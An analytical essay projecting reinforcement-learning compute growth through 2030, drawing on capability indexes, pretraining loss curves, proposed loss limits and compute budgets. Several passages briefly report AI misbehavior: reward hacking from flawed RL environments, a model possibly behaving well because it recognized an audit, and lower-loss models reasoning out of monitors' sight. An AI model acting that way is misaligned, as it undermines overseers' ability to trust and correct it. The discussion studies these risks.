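Long tasks reduce the number of tasks a developer needs, but each attempt can take weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one attempt at a very large programming task that took 19 days and cost $2,600. The attempt was part of the MirrorCode benchmark, not RL training, but it shows how long a model can now work on one problem. At that price, 16 attempts at one task would cost about $42,000, and 24,000 such tasks would use about $1 billion of compute.

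An RL run can make only a limited number of updates if each one has to wait for attempts like these. The table assumes a run lasts nine months, which Epoch AI considers the sensible limit. The last column allows up to eight updates while an attempt is in progress, the amount of overlap that worked best for Khatri and colleagues.

| Time per attempt | Updates if each waits for new attempts | Updates with eight overlapping |
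|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,600 | 53,000 |
| 1 day | 270 | 2,200 |
| 19 days | 14 | 115 |

DeepSeek used 10,400 updates to train R1-Zero. If each attempt took a day, a developer could not make that many updates in nine months, even with the overlap. Long attempts need not limit how much compute the developer uses, because it could run more of them in parallel and learn from a larger batch at each update. But they do limit how often the model can improve and then try again. They also produce fewer scores for the same compute. Developers can avoid much of the problem by mixing short and long tasks, or by splitting a long task into stages and scoring each one separately.

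Experiments use compute that could otherwise go to the final run. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours, at most a quarter of the compute for their study. Many of the other runs used up to 16,000 GPU-hours each to test a single design choice. Their method could reduce the compute needed for experiments, because it predicts the result of a long run from a shorter one. But a frontier developer also has to test new tasks, graders and mixtures of skills.

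AI agents have made it much easier to write code for experiments, but running the experiments still takes chips. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, cites OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research, which showed that researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. A shortage of compute would explain this, but so would running larger experiments or choosing them more carefully.

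### Progress had not clearly slowed by August 2026

If these limits, or the cost of growth after parity, had already slowed RL, the best models might have started to improve more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a rough test of this. Epoch AI's published scores cover models released up to mid-August 2026. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the highest score rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was 14.9.

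To see whether the index could detect a slowdown, suppose RL compute caused all of the increase in the index's growth, from 6 points a year before reasoning models to 14 after them. Suppose also that at the start of 2026, RL compute went from growing tenfold every four months to growing tenfold every 20 months. The extra 8 points a year would shrink to 1.6, and the index would rise by about 7.6 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 in December 2025, the best model would have reached about 159 by June. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and even the low end of its 90% interval was above 159.

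No model released in the next two months beat that score. By mid-August, the old trend predicted a record of 164.5 and a slowdown predicted about 160, so the actual record was roughly halfway between the two. A two-month gap isn't unusual, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record. The data are evidence against a large slowdown at the start of 2026 but cannot rule out one that began in the summer. Other evidence from the autumn shows little sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

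Industry-wide trends can hide differences between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's faster progress to AI agents helping its researchers, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

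The ECI scores partly support this reading. The table compares the first and last model in each period, so the rates are sensitive to the models chosen.

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 2023–24 | 2 | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, 2024–26 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2024–25 | 13 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, 2025–26 | 22 |
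| xAI | Grok-2 to Grok 4, 2024–25 | 28 | Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, 2025–26 | 8 |

OpenAI's earlier rate is very low because the period starts with GPT-4, which was a large jump. Anthropic's best score rose unevenly in its earlier period, by 7.5 points in the four months up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and then by less than 3 in the next five months. RL may have given Anthropic a first boost in early 2025 that a single trend line doesn't show.

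Anthropic's later speed-up has several possible causes. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that one jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits METR's data well. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could produce a jump that a company cannot repeat.

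If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's record rose steadily partly because two companies sped up at different times. That would make the steady trend weaker evidence that RL can keep producing gains at the same pace, because the next company may have no such speed-up left. But OpenAI's own progress stayed fast for at least 19 months after o1-mini, though pretraining may have been producing some of the gains in place of RL by then. *gw's Shortform* (2026) dates OpenAI's recovery in pretraining to around March 2026.

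xAI is the only developer in the table known to have reached parity, and its progress did slow afterward, from about 28 points a year to about 8. That is what one would expect if RL had provided a cheap burst of improvement that ended at parity. It is also what one would expect of a company that had been catching up and had already copied the easiest improvements. The earlier rate includes xAI's one-time switch to reasoning models as well, and xAI has not said how much RL compute it used after Grok 4.

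## What happens to RL if pretraining speeds up or is capped?

When Josh You made his argument in May 2025, pretraining seemed to have stalled. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but OpenAI soon retired GPT-4.5, and developers shifted their attention to RL. In 2026, OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster, and its chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits to that improvement. Both matter for RL because developers have to divide the same chips between pretraining and RL.

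### OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. The losses are given as log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

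GPT-4o scored 0.904, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' figures. This means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, or about 47%. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732, or about 48%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold speed-up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

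Some of the change could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects an artifact and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in 2024. If the figures don't correct for that, they may understate progress before 2026, but the 2024 change can't explain a break in 2026.

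Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. It fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). It then fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year, with an unreleased model reaching 0.225 by November. Part of this doubling may come from how the models are dated, because the earlier ones are dated by release and the last one is unreleased. METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

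### Lower loss need not mean more compute

OpenAI did not publish the pretraining compute behind each point, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against it. GPT-4.5 offers a rough way to estimate how much compute the improvement would have needed if nothing else had changed. Its log-perplexity was 0.876, about 0.03 below GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's other base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the 0.03 drop is roughly what a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 achieved. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, log-perplexity fell by another 0.115, about four times as much. If each further tenfold increase brought the same 0.03 drop, Astra would have needed around 10,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, which is not feasible.

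However, GPT-4.5 may have improved unusually little for the compute it used. Magic, an American AI startup, published losses for its own base models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). On private code, the first two tenfold increases in compute each cut loss by 9–10%, but the third cut it by only 4%. At 9–10% per tenfold increase, the 13% fall from GPT-4.5 to Astra would take 20 to 30 times as much compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have grown about 17-fold in the 21 months between the two releases. More compute could therefore explain much of the fall only at the 9–10% rate, and better methods or data probably explain a good part of it.

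Small experiments show how large such gains can be. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold, or nearly twofold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may help large models less. Magic's figures come from larger models. The company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP.

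OpenAI's test set consists of code, so adding code to the pretraining mix could lower the measured loss with no extra compute and without an equal improvement in other areas.

gw, a LessWrong user, thinks the break in OpenAI's curve has a fairly ordinary explanation, and criticized METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, and then use spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough, because outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months. If gw is right, part of the speed-up is catching up and should not last.

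The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index show no matching break. In a December 5 note reported by Techkoll, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from that skill before 2026 and more from pretraining since. Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through RL, so this would mean that the source of OpenAI's progress shifted partly from RL to pretraining.

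### Faster pretraining can move RL's share either way

More pretraining compute lowers RL's share of training compute for a given amount of RL. If a developer whose RL compute matches its pretraining compute switches to a base model with five times the pretraining compute, it can grow RL compute fivefold before the two match again. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, that takes less than three months. A return to larger pretraining runs therefore delays the slowdown only briefly, unless pretraining compute keeps growing quickly.

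Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for each stage, and pretraining becomes four times as efficient. The developer could make an equally good base model with 25 units and move the other 75 to RL, raising the RL share to 88%. Or it could keep using 100 units for pretraining and get a better base model, leaving the RL share at 50%. Keeping the split is the better choice if the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The fourfold efficiency gain then adds the same number of points however much compute the developer uses for pretraining, so it doesn't change how much the next FLOP would improve the score in either stage. More efficient pretraining frees compute for RL only if the developer has some reason not to want a better base model.

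Developers also use pretraining to reduce the compute that RL needs. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data, relative to their size, as would minimize loss for the same compute. The resulting models are smaller, so they use less compute to generate text, including during RL. If a model has half as many parameters, the same RL compute covers twice as many tokens. RL's share of compute can therefore fall while the number of RL episodes rises, so a low share doesn't prove that a developer is doing little RL.

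### A limit on loss would favor RL

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One milestone could be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months, by early spring 2027.

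Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad capability in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before RL begins. However, developers would have to agree on a common test, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Several OpenAI employees stressed that the company had not made a specific proposal.

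A limit of this kind gives developers a reason, which they otherwise lack, to keep their base models the same. The table shows a developer that starts with equal pretraining and RL compute and increases its total training compute fourfold each year. With the limit, pretraining becomes twice as efficient each year, close to the rate Patel and Han found, and all the remaining compute goes to RL.

| | No limit: pretraining | No limit: RL | Loss limit: pretraining | Loss limit: RL |
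|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 400 | 400 | 50 | 750 |
| After two years | 1,600 | 1,600 | 25 | 3,175 |

With the limit, RL compute grows 7.5-fold in the first year and 4.2-fold in the second, compared with fourfold a year without it. After two years, the RL share is 99%, but RL compute is only about twice what it would have been. Even a strict limit cannot more than double RL compute for a developer at parity, because RL would already have received half of the total. If RL would otherwise have kept a 10% share, a limit could eventually multiply RL compute by ten. A limit therefore pushes developers towards RL most strongly when RL has a small share of their compute.

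The table assumes that a developer would use all its leftover compute for RL. It could instead train smaller models, run more experiments or serve more customers. Performance from RL on a fixed base model may also approach a ceiling, as in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, unless the developer keeps finding new tasks.

### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed Pachocki's openness but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it doesn't measure what RL adds. His comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reported the losses and scores below, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives matching figures.

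| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates roughly a model's minimum capability, not its maximum.

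SemiAnalysis says o3 shares GPT-4o's base model, while Greenblatt guesses that OpenAI used a newer one. The nearly equal losses fit SemiAnalysis's account, but they would also fit Greenblatt's if the newer base was hardly better at predicting code. In either case, a better base model can explain very little of the gain.

RL compute may not account for all 22 points, since developers also improved their data, fine-tuning and methods between these models. The same fall in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points even with no further progress in RL, but Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3.

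Another drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining, or by using a training objective other than next-token prediction, and then recover the lost ability later. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so hardly anyone would notice. Developers could also move next-token prediction into the RL stage. Bansal and colleagues have already combined the two methods in one stage with small models, so a workable limit would need to define where pretraining ends.

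Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards small, cheap base models with very intensive RL, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can train a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behavior.

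Anthropic also compared four models that went through post-training at about the same time. In an automated audit for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the larger models did better:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10.
- Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

This is weak evidence about substitution because the comparison concerns the size and quality of the base model, and Anthropic did not report how much RL each model had. It suggests that a better base may help alignment, but not that more RL on the same base would harm it. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the audit. Kaplan himself called the evidence preliminary.

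Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. Nobody has measured these two effects against each other, so it is unclear whether a small base with a lot of RL is more dangerous than a strong base with less.

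### Developers have replaced pretraining with RL before

The best evidence for substitution comes from OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Except for GPT-4.5, its pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet its models improved enormously. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the industry's best capability scores began to rise faster in April 2024. That is about five months before the first reasoning model, so RL may not explain all of the acceleration, though its start is hard to date exactly.

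OpenAI's pretraining ran into technical problems in 2024, not a cap, and RL happened to be an alternative that took little compute to scale up. That is no longer true for a developer whose RL compute matches its pretraining compute, so a limit on pretraining now would probably cause a smaller shift to RL than in 2024. Google would have more room to scale up RL if its RL share was still as low as SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025.

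On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and focus on security and alignment research. If it moved the chips reserved for pretraining to RL, that would be direct evidence of substitution between the two. But six weeks is short, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the RL compute figures that would show such a shift.

### Other limits would affect RL differently

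The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, supports a limit on loss but considers it incomplete. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version, under which developers would train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. If so, the limit would still allow the most important route to more capable AI, post-training, and developers would have a strong incentive to pursue it.

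They also worry that companies could manipulate perplexity. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and still be very capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but there could be subtler ones. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could progress very quickly if the limit ended. RL compute might then fall as a share of the total almost as fast as it had risen.

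Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because they think delay is useful and developers could later extend an agreed standard to post-training. Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, where he asks whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training and says he prefers limits on compute.

A limit on total training compute would have the opposite effect to a limit on loss. Developers could still move compute from pretraining to RL, but if the two started out equal, this would at most double RL compute. After that, RL could not grow until the limit rose. The limit would also have to count any RL that a developer later adds to an old base model, or companies could avoid it by spreading their training over several releases.

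Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of capability after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. If the limit applied to final capability, a developer would gain nothing by switching to RL, because improvements from either stage would count toward it. The RL share would then depend on which stage reaches the permitted level more cheaply, or more safely if the limit also covers misaligned behavior.

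## Which total must RL compute track, and how large could it be by 2030?

Once RL can no longer take a larger share of compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Josh You took that total to be the compute used in the largest training runs, but a training run uses only part of a developer's chips. Most of the rest run experiments or serve customers, and a company that wanted much more RL for one model could take chips from either use.

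### Four possible ceilings

The table starts with a model at parity and shows how far its RL compute could grow if the company got no new chips. It measures compute in money and uses Denain and Wu's estimates that final training runs take 10–23% of research compute.

It also assumes that research takes half to two thirds of the company's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's research share at about half in 2025. According to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year. Epoch AI cites a report that $4.1 billion went to training models, which would be 56%. The research share was probably closer to two thirds in the first half of 2026.

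| Ceiling on RL compute | Possible growth from parity |
|---|---|
| The model's pretraining run | None |
| All training of that model | 2× |
| All of the company's research compute | 9–21× |
| The company's entire fleet, including chips that serve users | 13–42× |

The last two rows treat all of a company's final runs as a single model. A company that trains several models a year has more room to expand RL on any one of them.

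Pretraining compute limits RL compute only if RL stops being useful once it has used as much compute as pretraining, and Cursor almost certainly exceeded that amount with Composer 2.5. The training budget for one model is a firmer limit because it includes RL, but the company decides how large that budget is.

Raising the budget to the level of all research compute would mean giving up experiments, which AI may be making more valuable. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI agents double effective research labor while compute stays fixed, both software progress and the value of an extra chip for experiments rise 1.46-fold. Developers therefore have more reason to keep chips for experiments as their agents improve.

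Moving chips from serving customers to RL reduces revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $5. If customers were waiting for capacity, moving $1 billion of that compute to RL could cost over $5 billion in sales. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages will be worst for long-context work by AI agents, which needs the same kind of capacity as RL on long tasks.

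The choice of ceiling has little effect on when the slowdown comes. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, RL would go from parity with pretraining to using all of the company's compute in six to eight months. The old pace therefore could not have lasted long under any of these ceilings. But the choice of ceiling could change the amount of RL compute in 2030 by a factor of ten or more.

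### A typical Claude model uses about 1% of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic seems to be far below the higher ceilings. On December 4, Kaplan put most 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital, but it is unclear whether he was including RL.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same thing that day, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some of the models had advanced the frontier, and that some used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish also clarified that the figure covers post-training, including RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong. This clarification is second-hand, but it is the only direct evidence on the question. If it is right, any of these models with an RL share of 50% or less used under 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL.

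xAI probably used more than that a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that was RL, RL took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If xAI's launch chart showed chip time rather than FLOP, the figure would be roughly 0.9–1.7 × 10²⁶. In either case, RL on Grok 4 alone took at least about as much compute as the whole training of a typical 2026 Claude model.

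The 10²⁶ figure has some gaps:

- It covers "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too.
- Anthropic may have counted only the RL updates and not the generation of attempts. Including generation would raise the RL part by a third if every attempt goes into an update, and by more if Anthropic discards many of them.
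- If a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model probably doesn't count towards the smaller one's total.

Denain and Wu give a formula for turning FLOP into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

These cost estimates are based on a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU and prices between $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilization, which is typical of pretraining, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. The same compute would cost $560 million for RL at 10% utilization, and about $390 million if split evenly between pretraining and RL.

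Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, so those three figures are 0.6%, 1.4% and 1.0% of that. Across Denain and Wu's main ranges, the share runs from 0.3% at the low end for pretraining to 4% at the high end for RL.

Counting chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. That fleet could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days at 25% utilization, or ten days at 10%.

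Final training runs get less than half of the remaining money. Suppose research takes two thirds of the $40 billion, or about $27 billion a year. At the shares of research spending EconoTimes reported for July, AI-driven research would cost $3.2 billion a year (12%) and safety work $1.6 billion (6%), though the two may overlap. AI-driven research alone would use about eight times the compute needed to train one 10²⁶ FLOP model each year.

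If final runs take 10–23% of the $27 billion, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic could train roughly 7 to 15 models of that size a year. Much of the rest would go to scaling experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released.

Anthropic could therefore train one model with ten times as much RL compute as today without buying more chips. It hasn't done so, at least for most of its models, and McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. The compute available for one final run probably didn't limit RL on these models. A shortage of good tasks, weak returns or more valuable uses for the compute could each explain why Anthropic didn't use more.

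### Spending, chips and inference capacity grow at different rates

Projecting RL compute requires a growth rate for the total. Published rates range from 2.5x to 5x a year, partly because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 | 4× | Dollars |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Dollars |
| OpenAI's fleet, 2023–2025 | 4× | Peak chip speed |
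| All AI chips in the world, since 2022 | 3.3× | Peak chip speed |
| New AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Peak chip speed |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3× | Peak chip speed |
| World capacity to run AI agents, in the year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | Estimated agent workload |
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | FLOP performed |

Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

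AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so computing power can grow faster than spending. If developers got the full benefit, tripling spending in a year would buy 3.9 times as much computing power, and quadrupling it would buy 5.2 times as much.

Lately, though, scarcity has raised the price of compute. Epoch AI found that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter went to short-term commitments. According to the company's filing, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year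 contracts. If the premium is 50%, the $9.9 billion bought only as much as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices. Anthropic's computing power therefore probably grew less than its spending, which tripled between the first and third quarters.

The growth rates for chips are lower because they cover the whole world, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. The 2.5-fold annual rate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, is for new chips. Epoch AI gives 3.3-fold for all chips in use, but that average includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The stock's growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year.

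The size of the largest data center matters mainly for pretraining, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record size has doubled every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of larger supercomputers. RL depends less on a single site because each attempt is independent of the others. A developer can generate attempts in several data centers and send the text to the one that updates the model.

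The most useful figure for RL may be the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents, since RL uses most of its chip time to generate attempts. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares this with 2.6-fold growth in ordinary computing capacity. The two figures differ because they measure chips differently. Epoch AI's standard unit, the H100-equivalent, is based on a chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second, as the *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit text generation more than arithmetic does.

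Suppose a developer keeps the same fraction of the world's chips, and generation takes 80% of RL's chip time. If generation becomes 4.6 times as fast and updates 2.6 times as fast, total RL throughput grows by

$$\frac{1}{0.8/4.6 + 0.2/2.6} \approx 4.0$$

RL compute in FLOP would also grow about fourfold, although the chips' peak speed grew only 2.6-fold, because the chips would spend less time waiting for data. This cannot continue for long, because utilization would have to rise 1.5-fold a year and would go from 10% to the 25% typical of pretraining in slightly over two years. Better inference hardware could therefore multiply RL compute by two or three once, but it could not permanently speed up its growth.

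### RL compute could grow 40- to 250-fold by the end of 2030

The simplest projection assumes that one model keeps getting the same fraction of the company's compute. RL compute then grows as fast as the company's total compute, or faster if RL takes up a growing share of the model's training. The table covers the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Growth in total compute per year | Growth over four years | Maximum RL growth if its share starts at 50% | Maximum RL growth if its share starts at 10% |
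|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 39× | 78× | 390× |
| 3× | 81× | 162× | 810× |
| 4× | 256× | 512× | 2,560× |

The last two columns are upper limits because they require RL to end up with nearly all of the model's training compute. If RL's share rose from 10% to only 50%, it would grow fivefold instead of tenfold, and RL compute would grow 405-fold in the middle row. The starting share matters more here than the growth rate. A developer with 2.5-fold growth and a low RL share could increase RL compute more than one with threefold growth whose RL compute already matches pretraining.

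If RL's share stays constant, RL compute would grow by 1.6 to 2.4 orders of magnitude over the next four years, compared with the four orders of magnitude on OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3. The last of those took four to seven months, while the next would take 25 months at threefold growth a year.

This comparison understates future growth in absolute terms, because OpenAI's curve starts from very little RL. A typical Claude model could have had at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL at parity. If a model at the end of 2026 has that much, growth of 39- to 256-fold would bring its 2030 successor to between 2 × 10²⁷ and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is at least 200,000 times the roughly 10²² FLOP DeepSeek used for the RL phase that produced R1-Zero. The largest models could start from several times more RL compute at the end of 2026.

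### What each growth rate would require

Four years of rapid growth from today's level would require enormous amounts of money, electricity and chips. The next table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic would need in 2030 if both grew at the given rate from the end of 2026.

| Growth in compute per year | Combined annual compute bill | Power needed by each company | Combined share of the world's AI compute |
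|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | $1.2 trillion | 60–75 GW | 24–32% |
| 3× | $2.6 trillion | 130–155 GW | 50–66% |
| 4× | $8.1 trillion | 405–485 GW | Over 150% |

The bill starts from about $90 billion a year, including $50 billion for OpenAI, and assumes compute becomes 30% more cost-effective each year. The power figures start from the 5–6 gigawatts that outside forecasters expect each company to have at the end of 2026. They assume computing power per watt improves by a third each year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025.

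The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They would have 24–32% a year later if their compute quadrupled while the world's grew 2.5-fold. The column assumes that the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

Fourfold annual growth until 2030 is therefore impossible for both companies unless chip production speeds up a great deal, since OpenAI alone would need more than the world's entire supply. Threefold growth is possible in theory, but the two companies would have to take half or more of all AI compute. Growth of 2.5- to threefold a year is more reasonable, though fourfold growth could last another year or two. OpenAI's plans fit this. It forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 and its computing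 power about 3.3-fold.

#### Money

Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay for more than three and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate. If spending quadruples, the same sum will last only 11 months.

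Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Its cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. If the whole sum is spread over a similar period, it averages $90–130 billion a year, or two to three times the current rate. Fourfold growth in compute would take Anthropic's annual spending to about $3.6 trillion in 2030, and its existing commitments would cover only a small part of that.

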